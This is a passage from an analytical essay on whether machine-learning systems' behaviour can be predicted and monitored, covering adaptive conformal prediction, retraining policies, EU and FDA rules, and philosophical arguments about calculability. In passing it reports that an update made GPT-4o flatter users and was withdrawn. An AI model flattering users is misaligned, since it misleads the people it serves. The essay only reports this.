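After 1,000 days, the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the target, and after 10,000 days within 0.19. The proof uses only the update rule and those two extreme cases. It makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them.

However, this guarantee does not apply to any particular day. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the stream of cases. If a tenth of a hospital's patients have a rare condition, the method could miss all of them and no one else and still reach its target. Misses can also cluster. After a long run of easy cases, the working level may be so high that the method could miss more than twenty cases in a row without violating the guarantee. An infinitely wide range also counts as a hit, although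 it gives the shop no information about its sales.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices and on county results in the 2020 US presidential election. A version with a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept its miss rate near 10%. They presented results for four of the twelve shares, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but reported that the adaptive version did well on all twelve. With a less suitable measure of error, its miss rate fluctuated much more.

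Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, a tenth of the size in the example. A small step keeps the ranges steadier, but it slows the response and weakens the guarantee. After 1,000 days, the miss rate could in theory still be 18 percentage points from the target. The method also needs the true answer after every case. Gibbs and Candès leave open what to do when answers arrive late or in large batches, as they do for loans.

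### Retraining, abstaining and keeping the old version

Adjusting the width of a forecast's range does not improve the forecast itself. That requires updating the model, which costs money and can introduce new faults. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared four policies on 1.35 million American loans. The study trained a model to predict defaults on loans issued before 2010, then followed it through yearly groups of loans from 2010 to 2018. It set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibration at 1. Recalibration adjusts the stated probabilities but leaves the order of the borrowers essentially unchanged.

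| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Average yearly change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift passes a threshold | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The fourth column adds the absolute yearly changes in AUC and calibration error. The last policy recalibrates after moderate drift if calibration is poor and retrains after severe drift. It achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. The stated cost is 12, but the one retraining and two recalibrations in the paper add up to 7. The extra 5 may be the initial training, and without it the saving would be larger.

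Rahman and Tabassum conclude that selective updates can make a system steadier than constant retraining. Their evidence is weak because they chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they report results, and the margins of error for the two policies overlap almost completely. Yearly retraining also did slightly better when they counted only changes for the worse.

The setting in the table was preferred because its results varied less from year to year, but steadiness is a doubtful goal, since a model that is equally bad every year is perfectly steady. Another threshold setting, with one fewer recalibration, cost less and had a lower average calibration error (0.026 instead of 0.032). Most lenders would presumably prefer the more accurate probabilities.

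The study also assumes that the lender knows a year's defaults by the end of that year, but some become known much later, so both the triggers and the retraining would have to rely on older data. Retraining can fail for other reasons. It lowered accuracy on the satellite images in *Wild-Time*, and where a model's predictions influence outcomes, retraining can keep adjusting to changes the model itself caused. Each update also needs new tests.

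Rahman and Tabassum did not test abstention, in which the system passes doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are among the 200 cases where it is least confident. If staff decide those 200, the model makes 40 errors in the other 800, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If its confidence is uninformative, the 200 cases contain only about 20 errors, and accuracy on the rest stays at about 90%. Abstention therefore depends on discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from errors. It also takes staff time, and a shift in the data may produce far more doubtful cases than staff can handle.

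Pan and colleagues argue that a system that recognises a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person should get credit for reliable behaviour. This is reasonable if the operator also reports how often the system hands cases over, because a system could avoid every mistake by handing over every case.

Keeping a fixed version protects customers from unannounced changes by the supplier, but not from drift in the world. In the loan study, the model without updates had the lowest cost but tied with the recalibrated model for the lowest AUC. A fixed version is most useful as a fallback, as when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users.

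### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system continues to learn in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

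The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act sets no general figure for acceptable accuracy, and collecting the required data does not make the correct answers available any sooner.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for future updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. It could then retrain a hospital device on recent patients and release the update fairly quickly, but only if the updated device passed the tests specified in the plan.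 The maker still has to predict which kinds of change it will need.

### Adaptation and its limits

The computer scientist Carlos Gershenson would rely less on foresight. In *Facing Complexity* (2011), he argues that interactions among the parts of a complex system produce information that nobody has at the start. Solutions calculated in advance go out of date when the problem changes, and sometimes the solution itself changes the problem. He therefore argues that designers should build systems that respond to unexpected events.

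Gershenson's main example is traffic. He thinks one can predict a car's position little more than two minutes ahead, so lights timed for average traffic will often be wrong. In his design, each light gives preference to the street with more demand. Cars on quieter streets wait until others join them, and a large enough group can trigger a green light before it reaches the junction. The lights thus coordinate without communicating directly, and he reports that waiting times fall by more than half.

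This is a good argument against relying on forecasts alone, and adaptive conformal inference supports it with a proof. Both methods work because feedback is fast and a single error does little harm. A traffic light can detect a queue within seconds, and a wrong decision delays some drivers by a minute. Gershenson accepts that prediction is useful and that some disturbances can destroy a system before it adapts.

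Late feedback allows errors to accumulate. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and learns after a year whether each borrower has defaulted. If a fault raises the default rate from 5% to 10%, the bank will have made about 600 additional bad loans before it learns the outcome of the first affected ones. Better adaptation cannot undo those loans. The bank could limit the loss by using a new model for only a few loans at first, but it has to decide this before it knows whether anything is wrong.

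When an error is irreversible, even immediate feedback comes too late for the person harmed. A system that keeps its long-run miss rate at 10% can still give a patient a fatal dose. The operator therefore needs to set a limit before the system acts, such as a maximum dose that the software cannot exceed. To do so, she must predict which outcomes would be intolerable, but not when the model will go wrong. Adaptive traffic lights, for example, have a separate safeguard that prevents two crossing streets from getting a green light at once.

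## Philosophical accounts of calculability

Several philosophers and social theorists think that more data, better theory or faster computers will never make it possible to foresee how a learned system will behave, because either computation itself or the world it describes is in some way incalculable. They use "calculable" in three different senses.

In the formal sense, a value is calculable if a fixed list of instructions produces it mechanically after a finite number of steps. Alan Turing made this definition precise in 1936 by describing an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

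In the practical sense, a value is calculable if somebody can obtain it soon enough to use it, ideally without running the whole process. For the bank whose default rate was 10% plus half its current prediction, the formula 20 − 20/2ⁿ gives the prediction, in percent, after n rounds of retraining. Chess has finitely many positions, so a program could in principle work out the best first move, but no computer could finish the job, and nobody knows a shortcut.

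The social sense concerns what people believe. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Max Weber described the modern conviction that one can, in principle, master everything by calculation. A society can hold this conviction even about things that nobody can calculate.

Writers on the subject also sometimes confuse whether the world can be calculated with whether the machine that calculates it can be. A weather program gives the same forecast every time it starts from the same values, but it cannot accurately predict the weather a month ahead. Tides, by contrast, are easy to forecast, and a neural network trained on tide tables could forecast them well even if nobody could explain its coefficients.

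### What no program can decide

The best-known limits on formal calculability concern questions about programs. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If it would stop, D runs for ever, and if it would run for ever, D stops. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it ran for ever. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

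Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting 7. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

These two theorems depend on programs that may run for ever, so they do not directly rule out a general test for whether a trained network is safe. An image classifier does a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops. A language model does a limited amount of work for each token, and its operator sets a maximum length for the answer.

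The number of possible inputs is also finite. For photographs with 150,528 colour values, each at one of 256 levels, that number has more than 362,000 digits. A program could in principle run the classifier on every input and check any property of its answers. Any such property is therefore formally decidable, although no computer could ever complete the check.

AI agents are a less clear case. If an agent can write programs, run them and store results without limit, predicting whether it will ever delete a certain file can be as hard as the halting problem. An operator who stops every agent after an hour avoids this difficulty, because she can find out what happens within the hour by running a copy in the same environment. But she may want the answer sooner, and Turing's argument, with a step limit added, proves that no general method can predict the outcome of every program much faster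 than by running it.

### Answers that exist but cost too much

Exact checks of ordinary networks run into a similar limit. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output 0. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proves that deciding whether any input within given limits leads such a network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. One can quickly check a proposed input by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds such an input quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which mathematicians have sought fast methods for decades without success.

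The proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLU units. If a, b and c are each 1 for true or 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when all are false. Replacing a with 1 − a gives "not a". By adding up many such expressions, one can build a network whose output reaches a certain value only if its inputs solve the whole puzzle. (Extra units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.) A fast way to check every network would therefore be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

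NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for an experimental system that keeps drones from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. They still proved several safety properties, because the method can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Today's language models are vastly larger, and checking them would also require an exact definition of the forbidden output, which is possible for "turns towards the other aircraft" but much harder for "flatters the user".

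Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved that for some tasks a stable and accurate network exists but no training algorithm can compute it. They studied tasks such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements, as medical scanners do. For some tasks, no algorithm has more than an even chance of producing a network accurate to four digits. On these tasks, an algorithm can reach three digits, but no fixed amount of training data is guaranteed to be enough, whereas two digits are possible with a limited amount. The theorem also holds with any other number of digits above two in place of four, and the lower accuracy levels shift to match.

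The theorem shows that the existence of a robust network does not guarantee that training will remove fragility. It concerns specially constructed tasks, however, and the same paper gives conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks. The theorem also leaves open how well one can predict the behaviour of an already trained network.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued for a more general barrier to prediction, which he calls computational irreducibility. His examples are rows of black and white cells, each row produced from the one before by a fixed rule. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. From a single black cell, this produces nested triangles, and one can work out any cell in the millionth row from the binary digits of its row and position. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour's previous colour if the cell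 itself and its right neighbour were both white, and takes the opposite colour otherwise. From the same start, the middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no visible pattern. Nobody has found a shortcut, so finding the colour of its millionth cell means computing all the rows before it.

A process is irreducible if no method gives its result with substantially less work than running it. Wolfram thinks most systems that look complicated are irreducible. If he is right, knowing all the rules of a system may give no advance knowledge of what it will do.

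Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible, and a process whose details are irreducible can still be predictable in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some apparently irreducible automata become predictable when their cells are grouped into blocks and some of the detail is ignored. Language models can also be predicted in outline. A random forest given nineteen numbers per question cannot reproduce a model's answer, but it can estimate fairly well whether the answer will be correct. In a 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Wolfram described a trade-off in which systems that rely more on irreducible computation are harder to train.

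Irreducibility also matters less when running the process takes little time and compute. Anyone with a copy of a language model can find its answer to a known question in seconds by running it. This does not help when the question is not yet known, or when the first run already has real consequences, such as sending a payment.

### Parisi and the number Omega

The media theorist Luciana Parisi (2015), in *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable*, argues that the incomputable is a condition of all computation and not just a limit on it. Her main evidence is a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin called Omega. Critics of technology have often described computing as mechanical repetition that returns only what a programmer put in, a picture Parisi thinks is out of date.

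Omega is the probability that a program eventually stops if its binary digits are chosen by tossing a coin until they form a complete program. A given program of k digits comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ. If a toy computer had only two programs that stop, one with a single digit and one with three, its Omega would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.

No algorithm can compute Omega for a full-scale computer. Anyone who knew its first n binary digits could run all programs side by side and add 1/2ᵏ whenever a k-digit program stopped. Once the total matched the known digits, any program of n digits or fewer that was still running would never stop, because stopping would push the total too high. This would solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n digits. Chaitin also proved that no program much shorter than n digits can print the first n digits of Omega. In this sense the digits are random, although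 Omega is a definite number.

Parisi concludes that "rules are always accompanied and infected by randomness", so that computing does more than the companies that use it intend and more than their critics describe. She is right that a person can know a program's rules without knowing its results. Turing and Chaitin proved that no finite set of axioms settles every question about programs, so it is a mistake to equate computation with foreseeable repetition.

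But her argument relies on the false claim, which she attributes to Chaitin, that the output of every computation is greater than its input. Díaz Alva (2023) makes a similar claim in *Technics and Contingency*. An image classifier is a counterexample, since it takes in 150,528 numbers and returns one label. Even when an output is longer than the input, it does not contain more information in Chaitin's sense. A short program can print a million digits of π, but that program is a complete description of them. In general, the information in an output cannot exceed the information in the program and its input by more than a small fixed amount. Ordinary computation therefore does not create more randomness the more it calculates, contrary to what Parisi writes. Language models that choose words at random usually get their random numbers from a formula, and anyone who knows its starting value can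 reproduce the numbers.

Her opening example, high-speed share trading, illustrates a different, practical limit. People need about a second to notice a danger and react, while trading programs decide within milliseconds. An analyst with the programs and a complete record of the orders could replay the events slowly and calculate every step, but traders cannot do this in time.

One can defend Parisi by reading her claim as one about computing as a whole, since nobody can survey in advance everything that programs may do. According to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi's *Introduction* (2021), Parisi's later work also puts more weight on interaction. If new inputs arrive while a program is running, the program's text alone does not determine the result. But this uncertainty comes from the program's surroundings, whereas the 2015 essay placed it inside computation.

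### Is contingency inside the computation?

Díaz Alva distinguishes three things people may mean when they call computation contingent: that it runs unstably, that its results are unpredictable, or that it brings something new into being. He also distinguishes two views of where contingency comes from. On the "externality thesis", it comes from users, faults and the world, while on the "internality thesis", it comes from computation itself.

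Fazi defended the internality thesis in her 2018 book *Contingent Computation*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a machine can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing proved that some functions are incomputable.
2. One can therefore always add further axioms to a system or further steps to a calculation, so formal procedures are never completely closed.
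3. This indeterminacy belongs to the procedures themselves and not to the world in which people use them.
4. Each computation settles some of the indeterminacy and so produces something new.

She takes the idea of settling an indeterminacy from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that reality consists of events that complete themselves.

In *Machines That Create*, Fazi (2024) treats a program as contingent even when it does exactly what it should. She states that this contingency is not randomness, unpredictability or error. A pocket calculator that gives 4 for 2 + 2 every time therefore counts as producing something new, even though its users can predict the answer.

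The argument works best against what Fazi calls metacomputation, the belief that calculation could account for everything there is. Gödel and Turing showed that calculation cannot settle every question even in mathematics. Step 4 is harder to accept, because the sum 2 + 2 leaves nothing undecided. If Fazi replies that she is describing what computation is, not how programs behave, then no program's behaviour could count for or against her view, and the view would give an operator no reason to do anything differently.

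In *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself* (2024), the media theorist Mark Hansen also draws on Whitehead but rejects a purely formal contingency. He argues that every computation is a concrete event involving data, hardware and electricity. People abstract the formal procedure from such events, and Hansen thinks Fazi risks mistaking this abstraction for the event itself. Drawing on the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, he adds that a physical measurement gives only an interval, and that differences too small to measure can grow until they have visible effects.

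Thinking Machines' experiment with the question about Richard Feynman gives Hansen some support, because other customers' requests affected the text even though the network's formal description did not include them. But the engineers could remove this influence once they found it. The measurement problem Longo describes is harder to remove. A slight difference in the light can move a pixel from one brightness level to the next, and a photograph close to the border between two classes may then get a different label.

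Díaz Alva regards the two accounts as complementary, with Fazi describing computation and Hansen the media that use it, such as sensors. Hansen accepts this only if formal contingency is one part of the contingency of the whole physical process. Hansen's version is more useful to an engineer because it draws attention to the hardware, server load and instruments. Díaz Alva thinks the abstract question matters too, because people who picture computers as deterministic will tend to assume that computers are meant to eliminate contingency. That may be so, but confirming it would require studying people's attitudes.

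In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2020) makes a separate argument that bears more directly on trained networks. She discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in a few days by playing against itself. She uses Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by company secrecy, by readers' lack of technical skill, and by a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, and training could supply the skill, but the mismatch would remain. Fazi therefore argues that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure allows a full translation between them.

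This opacity limits our ability to explain a program's behaviour more than our ability to calculate it. Anyone with AlphaGo Zero's coefficients can calculate its next move, and an amateur who could never guess that move can still confidently predict that the program will beat her. The opacity is also only partial, since people in the study that Buckner describes could often guess which labels machines would give to adversarial images.

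### From incomputable problems to one particular network

Any argument from incomputability to the unpredictability of a given system has to get from a fact about all programs to a fact about one:

1. No algorithm can answer certain questions about every program.
2. This trained network is a program.
3. So no algorithm can answer those questions about this network.

The conclusion does not follow, because a problem that no algorithm can solve in general may still have cases that can be solved. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Yet x + 2 = 5 is such an equation, and its solution is 3. Even Omega can be partly calculated, since Cristian Calude and colleagues calculated the first 64 binary digits of one version of it in 2002.

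| Question | Is there a mechanical procedure? | Can somebody get the answer in time? |
|---|---|---|
| What will this classifier answer for this photograph? | Yes | Yes |
| Does any possible photograph lead it to a forbidden answer? | Yes | Often not, for a large network |
| What is the best first move in chess? | Yes | No |
| Does a given program stop? | None that works for all programs | Yes, for many programs |

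Repairing the argument would require showing that the network is one of the hard cases. If the network's run is bounded, the difficulty can only be practical, and it has to be judged separately for each network and question.

A system's output can also be easy to calculate and still surprise its users. Any hospital with Epic's software could compute a patient's sepsis score. But hospitals did not know how those scores would relate to illness among their own patients, and they could not have learned this from the formula alone.

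### Weber, Heidegger and the belief in calculation

Weber illustrates the belief in calculation with a streetcar passenger. Unless he is a physicist, the passenger has no idea how the car moves, but he counts on its behaviour and plans his day accordingly. Weber makes the same point about money, betting that almost every economist in the hall would give a different answer to why one can buy something with it. Modern people therefore do not generally know more about the conditions they live under than earlier people did. They differ in their "knowledge or belief" that they could find out at any time if they wished. Weber calls the result disenchantment, because people no longer think they need magic to deal with mysterious forces.

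Ethika Politika (2017) points out that Weber's German here uses the subjunctive, the form for reporting what others believe, though readers sometimes treat this as his own opinion that everything is calculable. Weber also mocks the "big children" in the natural sciences who expect astronomy or chemistry to reveal the meaning of the world.

Trained networks complicate the belief Weber described, that one could learn how a technology works "at any time". His streetcar passenger could ask an engineer, who would explain the motor. A user of a language model could, in principle, do the model's arithmetic herself. With a billion coefficients, one token takes roughly two billion multiplications and additions, or about 63 years at one a second. She would then have the token but not an explanation of why the model produced it, and its developers might not be able to give her one either. She could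 therefore learn less about the model than Weber's passenger could about the streetcar. Researchers may find better explanations, but for now she has to base her trust on the model's record.

In *The Age of the World Picture*, a 1938 lecture that appears in English in *Martin Heidegger and the Question of Literature*, the philosopher Martin Heidegger argues that nothing can be calculated until a science has defined what can count as an object. Physics, for example, defines motion as change of place, treats all places as equal, and counts as events only what fits this plan. Its measurements can be exact because the plan comes first. Heidegger adds that when planning and calculation reach a gigantic scale, what seems entirely calculable becomes incalculable.

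A classifier with the labels "cat" and "dog" illustrates Heidegger's point. Its designers have decided that every picture shows one or the other, so it will label a fox as a cat or a dog, and testing its accuracy on pictures of cats and dogs will not reveal the problem. But people can discover that such a plan is poor. Doctors at Michigan compared Epic's billing-code definition of sepsis with a clinical one and found that the difference mattered. The clinical definition is also a plan, as Heidegger could answer, but his account offers no way to choose the better of two plans, and a hospital has to make that choice.

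### Laplace's demon and Comte's regularities

In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that could calculate the entire future because it knew the position of every particle in the universe and all the forces acting on them. This being, now called Laplace's demon, has become the standard image of a calculable world.

Physics gives several reasons why nobody could predict the future as Laplace's demon would. On standard interpretations of quantum theory, a particle's position and velocity cannot both be known exactly at the same time. In chaotic systems, small errors grow very quickly. Suppose a measurement is accurate to one part in a million and the error doubles every hour. After 20 hours, the error is as large as the whole range of possible values. An instrument ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 3.3 hours.

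In *Machine Demons*, the sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra (2026) argues that enthusiasm for machine learning in the social sciences confuses Laplace's idea with that of Auguste Comte. Comte, the nineteenth-century founder of "social physics", gave up the search for ultimate causes and looked for constant relations between observable events. According to Pardo-Guerra, machine learning finds relations of this kind. A model that predicts imprisonment rates from the features of a neighbourhood describes a regularity, but its users easily mistake this for a force that sends people to prison.

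The statistician Adolphe Quételet collected crime and suicide figures that hardly changed from year to year, and called his work "social physics". Even Comte thought such regularities needed a theory to organise them, and he coined the word "sociology" to set himself apart from Quételet. Pardo-Guerra sees machine learning as closer to Quételet's work, because its patterns explain little until somebody connects them with a theory.

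He gives three reasons why more data or computing power will not remove the limits. The first is that social categories are unstable. People may change in response to how others classify them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect, whereas an object's mass stays the same when a physicist classifies it. Social categories also differ between places. British and American censuses, for example, classify race differently.

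Pardo-Guerra also argues that data depend on the circumstances in which people produced them. People decide what the learning problem is, which cases to collect and how to label them, and the model's makers then measure its success against those decisions. A billion social media posts come from more varied and less transparent circumstances than a thousand do. Finally, he argues that knowledge is more than information, because a community of researchers has to judge whether a pattern found by a machine means anything.

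Evidence from a large competition fits his scepticism. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported that 160 teams had tried to predict six life outcomes for children and their families, using thousands of variables. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The limit may not be permanent, because the data may have lacked relevant information.

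Comtean regularities can also be very useful, as Halley's table of deaths was for pricing annuities. Death is a much more stable category than social class, so the strength of Pardo-Guerra's first point depends on what one wants to predict. His point about knowledge concerns whether a pattern counts as a contribution to science, and a forecast can be accurate without contributing to science. Leaving out causes does the most harm when conditions change. For example, a city cannot learn from a correlation between dark streets and arrests whether new street lighting will reduce crime.

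### Predictions that help to make the future

Unlike Laplace's demon, which observes the universe from outside, social forecasters are part of the world they predict, and their forecasts can change it. In *Artificial Communication* (2022), the sociologist Elena Esposito argues that algorithmic predictions help produce the future they describe. Traditional statistics describes averages and leaves each person's future open, whereas an algorithm makes a forecast for a particular person, who may then be treated accordingly. If the police patrol the streets where a program predicts crime, they will find crime there and miss some of what happens elsewhere. The forecast then looks correct, and nobody sees what would have happened without it. Esposito considers wrong predictions less dangerous than confirmed ones that close off other possibilities.

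The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct despite such feedback, provided that people's reaction changes gradually with the forecast and stays within limits. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and the work on performative prediction showed how hard that is to learn from ordinary records. Esposito's main concern also applies to correct forecasts, since the bank that correctly predicted 20% defaults had itself caused half of them.

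### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The most sweeping claim about the world comes from Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their argument has two premises:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. No mathematical model can capture such a system in a way that a computer could run.
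3. So no computer can have intelligence that matches a human being's.

Landgrebe and Smith support the second premise by arguing that complex systems acquire new elements and relations, and respond differently in different contexts. They also describe these systems as non-ergodic, which here means that even a very long record of their past is not a representative sample of their future. Training a model requires a distribution to sample from, and they deny that complex systems have a suitable one. If they are right, the usual assumption that cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution fails for brains, languages and societies, and no test score can guarantee how a model will perform on them later.

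The conclusion about intelligence also requires the premise that a machine must model the brain to match what the brain does. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players without a model of how they think. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that Go has fixed rules and human conversation, which they argued machines would never master, does not. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that when people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona, they took the model for the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat doesn't demonstrate mastery of conversation, but GPT-4.5 did better than Landgrebe and Smith's argument would lead one to expect.

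Their second premise is more plausible if it concerns complete models of complex systems, but it does not rule out useful predictions about particular aspects of those systems. An anaesthetist has no complete model of her patient's brain, but she can predict that a certain dose will make him unconscious, and she watches his breathing in case he reacts unusually.
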